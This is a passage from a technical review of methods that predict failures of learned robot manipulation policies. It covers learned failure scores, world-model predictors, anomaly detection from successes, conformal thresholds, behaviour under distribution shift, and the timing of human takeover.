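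People could mark the failing steps by hand, as they did for ValueFormer, but this is slow. Hide-and-Seek infers them from whole-rollout labels with two losses. The first takes the highest score in a failed rollout and the highest score in a successful one, and requires the former to exceed the latter by a margin m:

L₁ = max(0, m − max s_t(failed) + max s_t(successful)).

Suppose the scores in a failed rollout are 0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4, and the highest score in a successful one is 0.3. With m = 1, the loss is 1 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.5. Minimizing this loss raises the 0.8 and lowers the 0.3. It doesn't act on the scores of the other steps, so the predictor doesn't have to score the steps before the mistake as failures.

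The second loss treats the largest jump between consecutive scores, here from 0.2 to 0.6, as the moment of failure. It penalizes the predictor unless the average score from that moment on exceeds the average before it by another margin. Here the averages are 0.6 and 0.23, a difference of 0.37, so a margin of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.13. Early in training, the largest jump is mostly noise, so Park and colleagues use only the first loss for the first 50 passes through the data.

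Neither loss guarantees that the predictor finds the cause of a failure. The predictor could satisfy the first loss by giving a high score when a robot stands still for a long time after dropping an object, if successful robots never do so. The highest score came late, on average 11 percent of the rollout after GPT-5.2's mark for OpenVLA and 7 percent for π0. The largest jump in score came within 2 percent of the mark for both policies. These are differences between averages, so early and late errors in individual rollouts could cancel out.

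Replacing the inferred moments with GPT-5.2's marks hardly changed the results on familiar tasks. Park and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. It stayed at 0.85 for OpenVLA and fell from 0.89 to 0.85 for π0. The marks were used only in the second loss, so this does not show that step labels are useless in general.

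Park and colleagues also trained a version of Hide-and-Seek that applied the rollout's label to every step, with all other settings the same. Hide-and-Seek's balanced accuracy was higher than this version's by 19.4 points with OpenVLA and 18.6 points with π0, averaged over familiar and new tasks. This comparison overstates the benefit over existing methods, because SAFE's MLP also uses whole-rollout labels and came within 3 points of Hide-and-Seek on familiar tasks with both policies. That gap is no larger than the variation between training runs.

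The comparison may overstate how well SAFE's MLP performs, though. Park and colleagues set thresholds from successful rollouts and extended the short ones by repeating their last score. SAFE's cumulative score can keep growing in a failed rollout after all the successful ones have ended, so it can cross the threshold just because the attempt is taking longer.

On a real arm, Hide-and-Seek scored 0.97 on each of two groups of familiar tasks, moving cubes and handling kitchen objects. SAFE's MLP scored 0.99 on the cube tasks and 0.78 on the kitchen tasks. Each test set had only 36 rollouts, about 14 of them failures, so missing one failure lowers the score by more than 0.03. The 0.02 difference on the cube tasks is therefore not meaningful, but the 0.19 difference on the kitchen tasks corresponds to several rollouts.

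### Predicting from a world model

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight*, keep the whole-rollout labels and change the input. They argue that an image means little without the actions that led to it. For example, an image of a ring lying on the table is normal before the robot grasps the ring, but after the robot has tried to lift it, the same image means that the grasp failed.

Foresight starts from V-JEPA 2-AC, a world model that another team trained on internet video and robot recordings. It keeps the model's image encoder fixed and trains a new network to predict the next latent state from the current one and the actions the policy has just proposed. It uses this predicted latent state, rather than the observed one, as the input for each step. A Transformer, a network that can relate each step to all earlier ones, then computes the failure score. During training, every step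 gets the rollout's label, with weights that encourage high scores before or during the failure.

This design needs only camera images and proposed actions, so it also works with policies whose internal features are inaccessible. The prediction network and the failure predictor still need training on rollouts from each new set of tasks.

| Benchmark | Average length of a success, in steps | Balanced accuracy |
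|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long | 253 | 0.94 |
| ManiSkill-Long | 1,484 | 0.80 |
| BEHAVIOR-1K | 8,557 | 0.78 |

Zhang and colleagues compared Foresight with SAFE and with several methods that train on successes alone. On BEHAVIOR-1K, simulated household tasks in which a robot drives around and handles objects, the best of the other methods reached a balanced accuracy of 0.64. The AUROC figures were much closer, at 0.76 for Foresight and 0.72 for the best other method. The paper reports each method at the threshold setting that gave the highest balanced accuracy in cross-validation, so AUROC is probably the more cautious measure. By either measure, many failures in these long tasks are hard to tell from successes.

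Memory of earlier steps greatly improves prediction. On real arms with four different policies, a version that scored each moment separately had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.59, little better than chance. The Transformer reached 0.87 to 0.93 with three of the four. These results support the argument about the ring on the table, but they don't show how much the world model contributes compared with other image features.

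### Learning from successes alone

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue against collecting failures in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*. They cite a robot that needed about 2,000 attempts, or two hours, to gather its data, even though it reset itself after each attempt. They also doubt that any dataset could cover every kind of failure. In a simple simulated task, placing a square on a peg, one policy failed in at least six ways. It failed to pick up the square, dropped it early or late, or left it on the peg at various angles.

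The FAIL-Detect framework learns what success looks like from demonstrations that contain only successes. It raises an alarm when the current situation differs too much from them, because a failing robot should eventually leave the range of situations they cover. However, it can raise false alarms in harmless situations that are rare among successes, and it can miss dangerous situations that are common among them.

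Bayes' rule shows what the method assumes. If 20 percent of attempts fail, the chance that an attempt passing through situation x will fail is

risk(x) = 0.2 · P(x | failure) / [ 0.2 · P(x | failure) + 0.8 · P(x | success) ].

A predictor trained on successes alone can learn only P(x | success), which is how common each situation is among successful attempts. Suppose 20 percent of attempts fail. An odd but firm grip on the ring occurs in 1 percent of successes and 0.1 percent of failures, while a slight tilt above the peg occurs in 10 percent of successes and 60 percent of failures. The risk of failure is then about 2 percent with the grip and 60 percent with the tilt, but the predictor gives the grip a higher risk score because it is ten times rarer among successes. Ranking situations by their rarity among successes matches ranking them by risk if failures are spread evenly over all situations,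 or at least become more common wherever successes become rarer. The nearest-neighbour method compared with SAFE avoids this assumption by also measuring the distance to failures.

Xu and colleagues tried several ways to measure how unusual a situation is, including their own method, logpZO. It trains a network to transform observations from successful attempts into random noise with a standard bell-shaped distribution. The score is the squared distance of a transformed observation from the centre of that distribution, which tends to be large for unfamiliar observations.

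Another, random network distillation, uses two networks. One has random weights that never change, and the other learns to reproduce its outputs on successful data. The second network has had no practice on unfamiliar inputs, so the outputs differ there:

score = ‖f_random(x) − f_learned(x)‖².

The best scores reached a balanced accuracy of about 76 percent in simulation and 74 percent on a real two-armed robot that folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. These figures average the best score in each setting. No score was best in every setting, so a user who had to choose one in advance would get somewhat lower accuracy. LogpZO was the most consistent. Xu and colleagues noticed that the learned scores sometimes depended more on simple readings, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the camera image.

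### Combining two signs of trouble

Requiring a second sign of trouble can reduce false alarms. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called FIPER, which computes two scores. The first comes from applying random network distillation to the policy's internal representation of the camera image. The second measures how scattered the policy's actions are when it proposes many for the same observation. FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores, each summed over recent steps, exceed their thresholds.

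It measures scatter by entropy instead of variance, which solves a problem SafeDAgger had with cars that can overtake on either side. Suppose the policy proposes ten steering angles, five at −0.2 and five at +0.2. Their variance is 0.04, although the policy has two clear plans. If the ten angles were spread evenly between −0.2 and +0.2, the policy would have no clear plan, but the variance would fall to about 0.016. Entropy measures how evenly the proposals fill a set of bins. It is log 2, or 0.69, in the first case and log 10, or 2.30, in the second if each angle falls in its own bin. Entropy therefore rises when the policy becomes uncertain but stays low when the policy has several good options.

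FIPER needs very little data. Römer and colleagues used 50 successful rollouts for each of three simulated tasks and 10 for each of two real ones. The tests included altered objects and starting positions. They compared an alarm that requires both signs with one that requires either, using thresholds that varied over the attempt:

| Alarm requires | Failures caught | Successes left alone | Balanced accuracy |
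|---|---|---|---|
| Both signs | 91% | 65% | 0.78 |
| Either sign | 100% | 5% | 0.53 |

Nearly every successful attempt looked unusual or uncertain at some point. Requiring both signs before the robot requests help greatly reduces false alarms, but the robot still interrupts 35 percent of successful attempts. In 100 attempts with 20 failures, it would catch about 18 of the failures and raise 28 false alarms.

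FIPER trains without failures, but Römer and colleagues used failures to choose its settings. For each method they compared, they picked the time window length and threshold type that gave the best overall results in the test environments, which required knowing which test rollouts failed. The comparison is still fair because every method was tuned this way, but someone with only ten successful rollouts and no failures could not tune FIPER the same way.

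*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) does the opposite and raises an alarm when either of two signs appears. The first is a large distance between the policy's last-layer features and those from its training data. This is measured with the Mahalanobis distance, which scales a deviation by the usual variation in that direction. A deviation of 2 is large where features normally vary by 0.5 but small where they vary by 10.

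The second sign is disagreement between plans. Policies that output sequences of actions often predict a new sequence before finishing the last one, so the end of one plan overlaps with the start of the next. VLA-FAIL compares where the two plans would put the gripper and divides the difference by the distance the new plan covers during the overlap. A disagreement of 3 centimetres scores 0.1 when the arm is travelling 30 centimetres, but 1.5 when it is moving 2 centimetres to fit a ring over a peg. This scaling partly answers the objection to SafeDAgger's fixed threshold. VLA-FAIL also averages the score over time, because a robot can change its plan once without being in trouble.

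Computing both signs adds only 1 to 2 percent to the policy's prediction time. By contrast, STAC, an earlier method that compares successive plans using 256 samples of each, took 1.45 seconds per step in Xu and colleagues' tests, while logpZO took about 0.04 seconds.

Seligmann and colleagues tested VLA-FAIL on six real tasks, with about 80 rollouts for each task and policy. They report the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over thresholds that catch more and more of the failures. A perfect predictor scores 1. These are the results for π0.5, the larger of the two policies:

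| Task | Plan disagreement alone | Unusual features alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Drawer | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Cups | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Kitchen | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Stack T | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Mixer | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

Seligmann and colleagues conclude that only the combination of plan disagreement and unusual features is reliable across tasks. The table gives this limited support, because plan disagreement alone averages 0.83 and the combination 0.77. With the smaller policy, X-VLA, both average 0.94. A better reason to combine them is to catch failures that one sign misses. Plan disagreement works well when the arm moves jerkily, while unusual features more often reveal a robot that keeps repeating the same failed movement.

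Neither sign reveals a robot that confidently does the wrong thing. If someone asks the robot to put a ring on the left peg and it uses the right peg instead, every image may resemble a successful demonstration and every plan may agree with the one before. Seligmann and colleagues name two such cases, a policy that ignores its instruction and one that confidently stops. A predictor trained on failures could learn to recognise these cases if its training examples include them and its inputs include the instruction or features that depend on it.

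### How much do failures help?

Park and colleagues compared both kinds of predictor on the same rollouts. ACE is the part of FIPER that measures how scattered the proposed actions are. The figures are balanced accuracy on familiar tasks:

| Predictor | Trained on failures? | OpenVLA, LIBERO | π0, LIBERO | π0.5, VLABench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-Seek | Yes | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| SAFE, MLP | Yes | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
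| SAFE, LSTM | Yes | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| STAC | No | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| ACE | No | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

The best predictors trained on failures lead by about 20 points, but training on failures does not guarantee a large lead. SAFE's LSTM does hardly better than STAC in two of the three columns. A general vision-language model with no training on rollouts judged the OpenVLA videos frame by frame. It averaged 0.71 across familiar and new tasks, compared with 0.84 for Hide-and-Seek, and took over two seconds per step.

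The comparison puts methods that use no failures at a disadvantage. STAC and ACE had only 10 sampled actions per step. Park and colleagues also had to adapt STAC, which relies on overlapping plans, because OpenVLA predicts only one action at a time. ACE is one half of FIPER, and it was tested without the other half. The study also includes logpZO and random network distillation but, like the SAFE paper, uses versions trained on failures as well as successes, so those results don't show how well the two scores work with successes alone.

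Training required few failures. π0 succeeded in 84 percent of its LIBERO attempts, so the 210 training rollouts contained only about 33 failures, spread over seven tasks. On the real arm, about 28 of the 72 training rollouts for each group of tasks were failures. A few dozen failures are easy to collect when the policy fails often and breaks nothing, but at a failure rate of 2 percent, collecting 33 would take about 1,650 attempts.

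A robot could start with a predictor trained on successes and add failures as they occur. If the predictor raises no alarm, the attempt runs to its end and the outcome provides the label. Failures missed in this way are especially useful for training the next predictor because the first one did not recognise them. But this data excludes failures that the expert prevented, so the new predictor would have to be used alongside the old one or also be trained on rollouts without expert help.

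## What do the predictors do in situations unlike their training data?

Recorded failures cover only the conditions in which they happened. A situation is off-distribution for a predictor if it is unlike the predictor's training data. A robot can end up in such a situation because its environment has changed, because engineers have retrained its policy, or because the expert's help has taken it somewhere it would not have reached alone.

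### Three kinds of shift

The effect of each shift depends on what the predictor estimates:

| | Deviation classifier | Goal critic | Safety critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world changes | May predict agreement where the policy now errs | May give any estimate in an unfamiliar state | May give any estimate, with a lean towards "safe" if its data held few violations |
| Engineers retrain the policy | Old labels expire, but the expert's stored actions allow new ones | Describes the old policy until fresh attempts correct it | Has the right violations but the old policy's routes to them |
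| The expert intervenes | Gains labels wherever the expert steers | Gets fewer examples of how the robot's own trouble ends | Gets fewer violations to learn from |

Suppose a new lamp casts a shadow across the peg, and the policy starts to lower the ring too far to the left. Training determined the predictor's scores only for images like the recorded ones. The score for the shadowed peg could be high or low, depending on which recorded images the network treats as similar.

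An automatically adjusted threshold can hide such a change. ThriftyDAgger sets its threshold from the scores of earlier states. If the shadow makes every state riskier and the software keeps recalculating the threshold, the threshold rises too. The robot then requests human control at about the same share of steps as before, even though it fails more often.

When the policy is retrained, a deviation classifier is the easiest predictor to update, because SafeDAgger can relabel its stored frames without more driving. A goal critic needs data from new attempts to estimate how often the new policy succeeds. A toppled stand is a violation under any policy, but the new policy may approach the stand from a side where the safety critic has no data.

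New policy weights are a further problem for predictors that read the policy's internal features, because they change those features even when the camera image stays the same. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) measured the combined effect of new tasks and new weights on 434 recorded runs of four vision-language-action models on real arms. Predictors fitted on one task had an average AUROC of 0.62 on that task, which fell to 0.536, close to chance, after a switch to another task or policy version. Nearly all the switches changed both the task and the weights, so the fall can't be attributed to either one. For one of the models, π0, the AUROC didn't fall, since it was already only 0.58 before the switch.

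Interventions change the data more gradually. They keep the failures they prevent out of the data, and they also change where the robot goes. The robot resumes from wherever the expert left it, which may be a position that appears in neither the demonstrations nor its own attempts.

### Confident guesses about untried actions

A goal critic can be wrong even in a familiar state if the policy chooses an action that nobody has tried there. This happens because the critic's training target, γ · Q(s′, π(s′)), uses the critic's own estimate for the action the policy would choose next.

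Suppose that in every recording the expert lowers the ring straight onto the peg, which nearly always works. The policy would instead twist the gripper at that point, which works only 20 percent of the time. No recorded step starts with a twist, so no training target corrects the network's estimate of the twist's chance of success. That estimate comes from data on similar actions and might be 0.95.

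The error then spreads backwards. The step that brought the ring above the peg gets a target of about 0.95, and then the grasp does too. The critic's risk estimate is 5 percent throughout the attempt, when it should be 80 percent. The training loss doesn't reveal the error, because the estimates match targets that contain the same error. The output doesn't reveal it either, because 0.95 looks the same whether it is based on hundreds of attempts or none.

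Safety critics use the same kind of target and can also wrongly score an untried action as harmless. Recovery RL uses the higher of two critics' scores, which helps when they disagree, but both critics learned from the same recordings and may be wrong about the same untried actions. AIM is more vulnerable to such errors because its target uses the highest-scoring next action, so one wrongly high score for an untried action is enough to cause needless requests. SafeDAgger's classifier can also misjudge a state, but its training has no Bellman backups to spread the error to other states.

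The way to correct a predictor's estimates for untried actions is to let the robot carry out its own choices and record what happens. ThriftyDAgger's regular test attempts do this if their results are used to train the critic, but the paper is inconsistent about whether they are. The attempts also correct the estimates only for the conditions in which they take place, and each time the policy is retrained, it chooses new actions that the robot hasn't tried.

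### Is SafeDAgger's classifier more robust than its policy?

Zhang and Cho expect their classifier to work better in unseen states than the policy does, because it is trained on separate recordings and its task is simpler.

The separate recordings support little of this claim. They make the classifier less optimistic about ordinary driving, but they contain only states the expert reached, and Zhang and Cho note that one could equally set aside part of the policy's first training set. In later rounds both models learn from the new frames, so the classifier has no advantage there either.

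The argument from simplicity is better. A rule with few details takes fewer examples to learn and may carry over to a new road. The classifier evidently carried over to the bends of the test tracks, where the cloned policy drove perfectly with its help. But the test used the same simulator and expert program as training, and it measured the classifier and the policy together, so it doesn't show which of them lost more accuracy on the new tracks.

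A simple rule can also fail completely when the shortcut it relies on stops working. If the classifier has learned that empty roads are safe, it will wrongly classify an otherwise empty road with a fallen tree on it as safe.

The classifier reuses the policy's image features, which makes this more likely because training shaped those features to pick out what mattered on the training tracks. If no training image contained a fallen tree, the features may be almost the same with the tree as without it. In that case, the policy drives on and the classifier predicts agreement.

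A predictor that relies on shared features can still sometimes detect an unfamiliar image, because the image can disturb those features. A predictor with its own image encoder, such as Foresight, does not depend on shared features. But no camera-based predictor can detect a change such as worn gripper pads until it affects the robot's movements.

### Trusting risk only in familiar states

In ThriftyDAgger, Hoque and colleagues make the opposite assumption, that a learned risk estimate can be trusted only near the states the critic was trained on. Their robot therefore requests help whenever the copies of its policy disagree strongly, and the critic decides only in the remaining, familiar states. Control returns to the robot only when the deviation is small, which they also treat as a sign that the state is familiar enough to trust the risk estimate.

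They tested a version without this check for unfamiliarity, in which only the critic could trigger requests:

| Ring task | Successes alone (of 100) | Successes with help (of 20) | Requests per successful attempt with help | Expert actions per successful attempt with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk only | 49 | 12 | 0.33 | 2.5 |
| Risk and unfamiliarity | 73 | 20 | 1.35 | 21.3 |

The gap between 12 and 20 successes is too large to put down to chance, which would produce one that size about 0.3 percent of the time. The risk-only robot also did little better with help than without, so its requests may have prevented few failures, if any. At its unaided success rate of 49 percent, we would expect about 10 successes in 20 attempts, and chance would give 12 or more about a fifth of the time.

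That fits the view that a critic misses trouble in unfamiliar states, but the two versions also differed in other ways. The risk-only version trained without the unfamiliarity check, which left it with a weaker policy. It could also make fewer requests, because ThriftyDAgger sets each threshold separately so that 1 percent of earlier states would trigger it, and the full version, with two thresholds, can therefore request control about twice as often. A fairer test would switch off the unfamiliarity check on the finished full policy and let the critic make as many requests as both checks could together.

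The rule can also cause unnecessary requests for help, since unfamiliar situations are often harmless. *SAFE* makes this objection for vision-language-action models, which are meant to handle new instructions and objects. A robot that asks for help whenever something is new would ask throughout every new task. FIPER's results suggest how frequent false alarms can become. When either of two signs was enough to raise an alarm, only 5 percent of successful attempts ran without one.

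How well unfamiliarity predicts failure seems to depend on the tasks. Jadhav and colleagues changed the lighting, objects, camera and gripper wear in simulation, and scored attempts by how far the policy's features lay from those of earlier successes. On ten tasks in the same kitchen, this distance score had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.70 for a predictor trained on successes and failures. On ten longer tasks, the distance score had an AUROC of 0.66 and the trained predictor 0.71.

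### What a conformal threshold guarantees

Many recent predictors set their threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that limits false alarms without assuming anything about how the scores are distributed. It needs successful attempts that the predictor did not train on. Suppose there are nine, with these highest scores (invented):

0.12, 0.18, 0.21, 0.25, 0.30, 0.34, 0.41, 0.47, 0.62

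To interrupt at most 10 percent of successful attempts, the user sets the threshold at 0.62, the highest score among the nine earlier successes. If the next successful attempt takes place under the same conditions, each of the ten is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new one has a 1 in 10 chance of exceeding 0.62. For a limit of 20 percent, the threshold would be 0.47, the second-highest score, because a new success has a 2 in 10 chance of ranking among the top two.

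In general, with n successes and a permitted false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the score at position

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up,

counting from the lowest. With eight successes and α = 0.1, k is 9 and there is no ninth score, so no finite threshold can give the guarantee. The software of Jadhav and colleagues accordingly refuses to start with fewer than nine successes in the calibration set.

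The guarantee is an average over all the sets of nine successes that the user might have collected. A particular set may contain only low scores. About 13 percent of the time, a threshold based on nine successes will interrupt more than 20 percent of later successes. Collecting more successes reduces this variation.

Each attempt contributes one score to the calibration, because consecutive steps are too similar to count as separate draws. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) calibrates on whole attempts for this reason. The threshold can still vary over time, as in SAFE, which calculates one for each moment of the attempt. The score of a new successful attempt is then guaranteed to stay below the threshold throughout the attempt with probability 1 − α.

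All of this assumes exchangeability, which means that the new attempt could be swapped with any of the old ones without making a difference. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which uses such thresholds for a two-armed robot, lists reasons why real robots violate this assumption, including hardware wear, drifting sensors and changes in how operators behave. If the shadow on the peg raised every score in the example by 0.2, two of the nine successes would exceed 0.62, and the false-alarm rate would be about 20 percent instead of 10.

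If the shadow lowered every score by 0.2, there would be hardly any false alarms, but failing attempts would also score lower, and more of them would go unnoticed. The guarantee would still hold, because it limits only false alarms. Even with no shift, a predictor that output random numbers would satisfy the guarantee while catching only 10 percent of failures. The same method can limit missed failures, but it requires held-out failures that resemble the new ones.

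*World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) calibrates one band of scores on successes and another on failures. An attempt whose score falls outside both counts as off-distribution, so the robot can distinguish a known kind of failure from something new. The bands can go out of date when conditions change, and then need recalibration.

### New tasks

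SAFE's developers tested it on tasks that they had kept out of its training data, 3 of the 10 in LIBERO and 1 of the 4 for each robot in SimplerEnv. The table gives AUROC averaged over the simulated tests:

| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE, MLP | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| SAFE, LSTM | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| LogpZO, trained on successes and failures | 0.80 | 0.71 |
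| Mahalanobis distance | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Plan disagreement, one sample (no OpenVLA) | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The trained networks clearly outperform methods that use stored examples only on new tasks. Methods based on stored examples or distances probably depend more on how a particular scene looks. In SimplerEnv, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.53 on new ones. Plan disagreement isn't learned from past tasks, so its score barely drops on new ones, though it starts lower.

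The results behind these averages differ widely between policies. The AUROC of SAFE's MLP did not drop with OpenVLA, but fell from 0.90 to 0.80 with π0-FAST. The AUROC also compares attempts from different tasks, so a predictor can score higher by recognising which tasks are hard, even if it can't distinguish failing from successful attempts at the same task. Jadhav and colleagues avoid this by comparing attempts only within a task.

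The LIBERO tasks were also new only to the predictor, because the policies had already been fine-tuned on that benchmark. The real arm is a harder case because its policy had no extra training for the 13 tasks. No method exceeded an AUROC of 0.64 on new tasks there. SAFE suggests that the real tasks were more varied and their failures had less in common.

The conformal thresholds were also less reliable on new tasks. SAFE set them using familiar tasks, which breaks the assumption that calibration and test data are exchangeable. In three of the five tests, it flagged more successful attempts as failures than its target allowed.

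### Altered camera images

Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, ran OpenVLA on the same five LIBERO tasks with and without a black rectangle over part of the camera image. The rectangle reduced its successes from 57 of 100 attempts to 17. They then trained a linear probe, a predictor that computes a weighted sum of OpenVLA's internal activations, to recognise the last steps before a failure.

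The AUROC here compares steps close to the failure with earlier steps of the same failed attempts, while the one used so far compares failed attempts with successful ones. On attempts with the rectangle, the best of three probes scored 0.972. On attempts with a shifted camera image (camera jitter), the same probe scored 0.689 without retraining. Disagreement between the actions OpenVLA chose for slightly altered images scored 0.496, no better than chance.

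The high figure probably overstates the probe's performance. The attempts used for training and testing started from the same object positions with the same random seed, so the probe may partly recognise familiar scenes. The lower figure of 0.689 is a better measure of how the probe handles a new kind of disturbance, although the starting positions were the same there too. It shows that the probe detects more than the black rectangle, but the probe could still be detecting poor image quality in general, or how far the task has progressed.

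The same probe also raised an average of 3.32 separate warnings per attempt on unaltered images. Some may have been justified, since OpenVLA often fails on these too. But frequent warnings were likely because Mahato and Ren set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores of individual steps, so that about 1 step in 20 would exceed it. If the steps were independent, an attempt of 300 steps would almost always trigger a warning. In practice warnings cluster, and this probe's were active only 2.63 percent of the time, but that still meant several interruptions per attempt on average. Calibrating on each attempt's highest score would have avoided this but led to fewer detections. The average was also measured on the same attempts used to set the threshold, so it could be higher on others.

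### Preparing for a shift in advance

If engineers can guess what will change, they can include it in the training data. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) adds distracting objects, clutter or reworded instructions to known tasks and runs the policy again. It uses the new rollouts both to train SAFE's predictor and to set its threshold.

They measured the result by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. A perfect predictor scores 1. The figures are averages over nine threshold settings, under conditions that differed from the original training data:

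| Policy and test | Alarm in every attempt | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, real arm | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE in every test, but with π0 on the real arm, a robot that asked for help in every attempt would have scored higher than both. Such a robot gets a high F1 when most attempts fail, because F1 doesn't count the successful attempts in which a robot rightly didn't ask for help. Still, a score of 0.54 leaves much room for improvement. Rajaprakash and colleagues also report a "ROC-AUC", but it is not the AUROC used here, since a robot that always asks for help scores 0 on it and would score 0.5 on AUROC.

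The method covers only the changes that someone thought of, and Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't restore the conformal guarantee. The guarantee would hold if new attempts had the same mixture of ordinary and altered conditions as the calibration set. Even then, an overall false-alarm rate of 10 percent could mean 2 percent in ordinary conditions and 18 percent in altered ones.

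### Learning from outcomes after deployment

Jadhav and colleagues let the predictor continue to learn while the robot works. Their method, SFF, keeps most of the network fixed and recalculates only its last layer after each attempt. The new weights θ essentially minimise

Σ w · (y − θ · z)² + a · ‖θ − θ₀‖²,

where z is the output of the fixed layers at one step, y is 1 if that attempt failed and 0 if it succeeded, and w gives every attempt about the same total influence. The last term pulls the weights towards their original values θ₀, which keeps a handful of outcomes from overturning what the predictor learned before deployment.

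On the recorded real runs, SFF raised the average AUROC after a switch from 0.536 to 0.656. Refitting the predictor from scratch at the moment of the switch gave 0.613, and retraining on all past runs every 20 runs gave 0.625. SFF was no better than the frozen predictor in the first ten runs after a switch, but in runs 21 to 30 it scored 0.71 against the frozen predictor's 0.51. On the original task, where nothing had changed, SFF did worse than the frozen predictor, scoring 0.56 against 0.62.

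SFF adjusts its threshold τ separately, and only after successful attempts:

τ ← τ + 0.05 · (f − 0.1),

where f is 1 if the attempt raised a false alarm and 0 if it didn't. A false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045, and a quiet success lowers it by 0.005. The two balance when one success in ten raises a false alarm. After N successes, the false-alarm rate so far is certain to lie within 21/N of the target, even if conditions have changed. This is a weak promise at first, since 21/N is still 0.21 after 100 successes, but after 1,000 it is about 0.02.

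The guarantee applies to the whole period, not to each set of conditions. In simulation, false alarms stayed between 8 and 9 percent overall but reached 19 to 37 percent when lighting and objects changed together. Updating the threshold only after successes was essential. When Jadhav and colleagues updated it after every attempt in one set of simulated tasks, alarms during failures raised the threshold, and the predictor caught 29 percent of failures instead of 94 percent.

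In all these experiments, the predictor's alarms never stopped an attempt, so every outcome became known. A robot that hands over control at each alarm would lose some of the outcomes that the threshold rule needs. With the middle threshold in the ring example, 8 successful attempts trigger false alarms and 72 trigger none. If the robot always finishes alone, the threshold rises by 8 × 0.045 = 0.36 and falls by 72 × 0.005 = 0.36, for no net change. If the expert takes over at every alarm and those attempts don't count, only the 72 successes without alarms affect the threshold, so it keeps falling and the robot asks for help more and more often.

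Counting every rescued attempt as a success causes the opposite error. The 23 requests then raise the threshold by a total of about 1.04, while the downward adjustments still total 0.36, so the robot asks less and less often, although 15 of the 23 requests were needed. Jadhav and colleagues acknowledge that stopping an attempt hides its outcome, and they have tested only with recorded runs. Other recent systems use different information to adjust their thresholds. According to their own papers, ARMADA uses missed failures and false alarms, and TimelyDAgger uses feedback from the expert. An expert who has just taken over can say whether the request seemed necessary, but can only guess what the robot would have done next.

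## Do alarms come before recovery becomes impossible?

A correct alarm is useful only if it comes while an intervention can still rescue the attempt. The time available depends on which intervention follows, so an attempt can have a different point of no return for each one.

### A separate deadline for each kind of help

Suppose the gripper holds the ring too loosely. Each movement of the arm works the ring further out, and after 20 seconds it will drop and roll off the table. An emergency stop freezes the arm, which prevents the drop but doesn't finish the task. A scripted retreat sets the ring down so that the policy can grasp it again. A skilled person can also set it down, and faster than the script, but has to take control first. The times below are invented:

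| Intervention | Must take effect by | Delay after the alarm | Latest useful alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | 19 s | 0 s | 19 s |
| Scripted retreat | 15 s | 0 s | 15 s |
| Skilled person | 18 s | 6 s | 12 s |

An alarm at 14 seconds comes six seconds before the ring drops, so a test that only compared alarm times with failure times would count it as early. It leaves enough time for the stop and the retreat, but the person would not take control until 20 seconds, just as the ring falls.

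In general, an alarm at time t is early enough if

t + d ≤ H,

where d is the delay before the intervention takes effect and H is the recoverability horizon, the last moment at which that intervention can still rescue the attempt with a stated probability. (The reachability values used to forecast constraint violations imply a similar horizon, for a robot that always takes the safest action it knows.) A person may have a later horizon than a script, because people can handle situations that nobody programmed for. As the table shows, the longer delay can more than cancel this advantage.

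*Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025) measured d in 20 trials in which an operator took over from a robot whose bolt driver had failed and tried to tighten the bolts by remote control. The operator had effective control 3 to 10 seconds after the robot was stopped. The operator succeeded in 19 trials. In the other, the robot arm collided with itself and the operator didn't notice.

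At ten steps a second, that delay is 30 to 100 steps, while the earlier gripper-and-stand example allowed only 15. The one-second forecast that Zhang and Cho tried for SafeDAgger would be too short for even the fastest of these handovers. The real delay could be longer, because the measurement starts when the robot stops and excludes the time a busy person needs to notice the request. *Physical AI* lists a bounded handover delay among the requirements for human takeover.

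The robot can avoid much of this problem by stopping first and then waiting for the person. If the loose ring stays in the gripper while the arm is still, a robot that stops at 14 seconds can wait as long as necessary. The deadline for the alarm is then 19 seconds instead of 12. The deadline for requesting a human is therefore often the deadline for a safe stop. Stopping first doesn't work if the ring keeps slipping under its own weight, or if the robot is a humanoid in the middle of a step.

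### Finding the last useful emergency stop

*PREFAIL* (Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues, 2026) measured this deadline directly. A robot arm carries an object on a flat tray at the arm's maximum speed, and an attempt fails if the object falls off. Only friction holds the object in place, so if the robot brakes too late, the object falls anyway.

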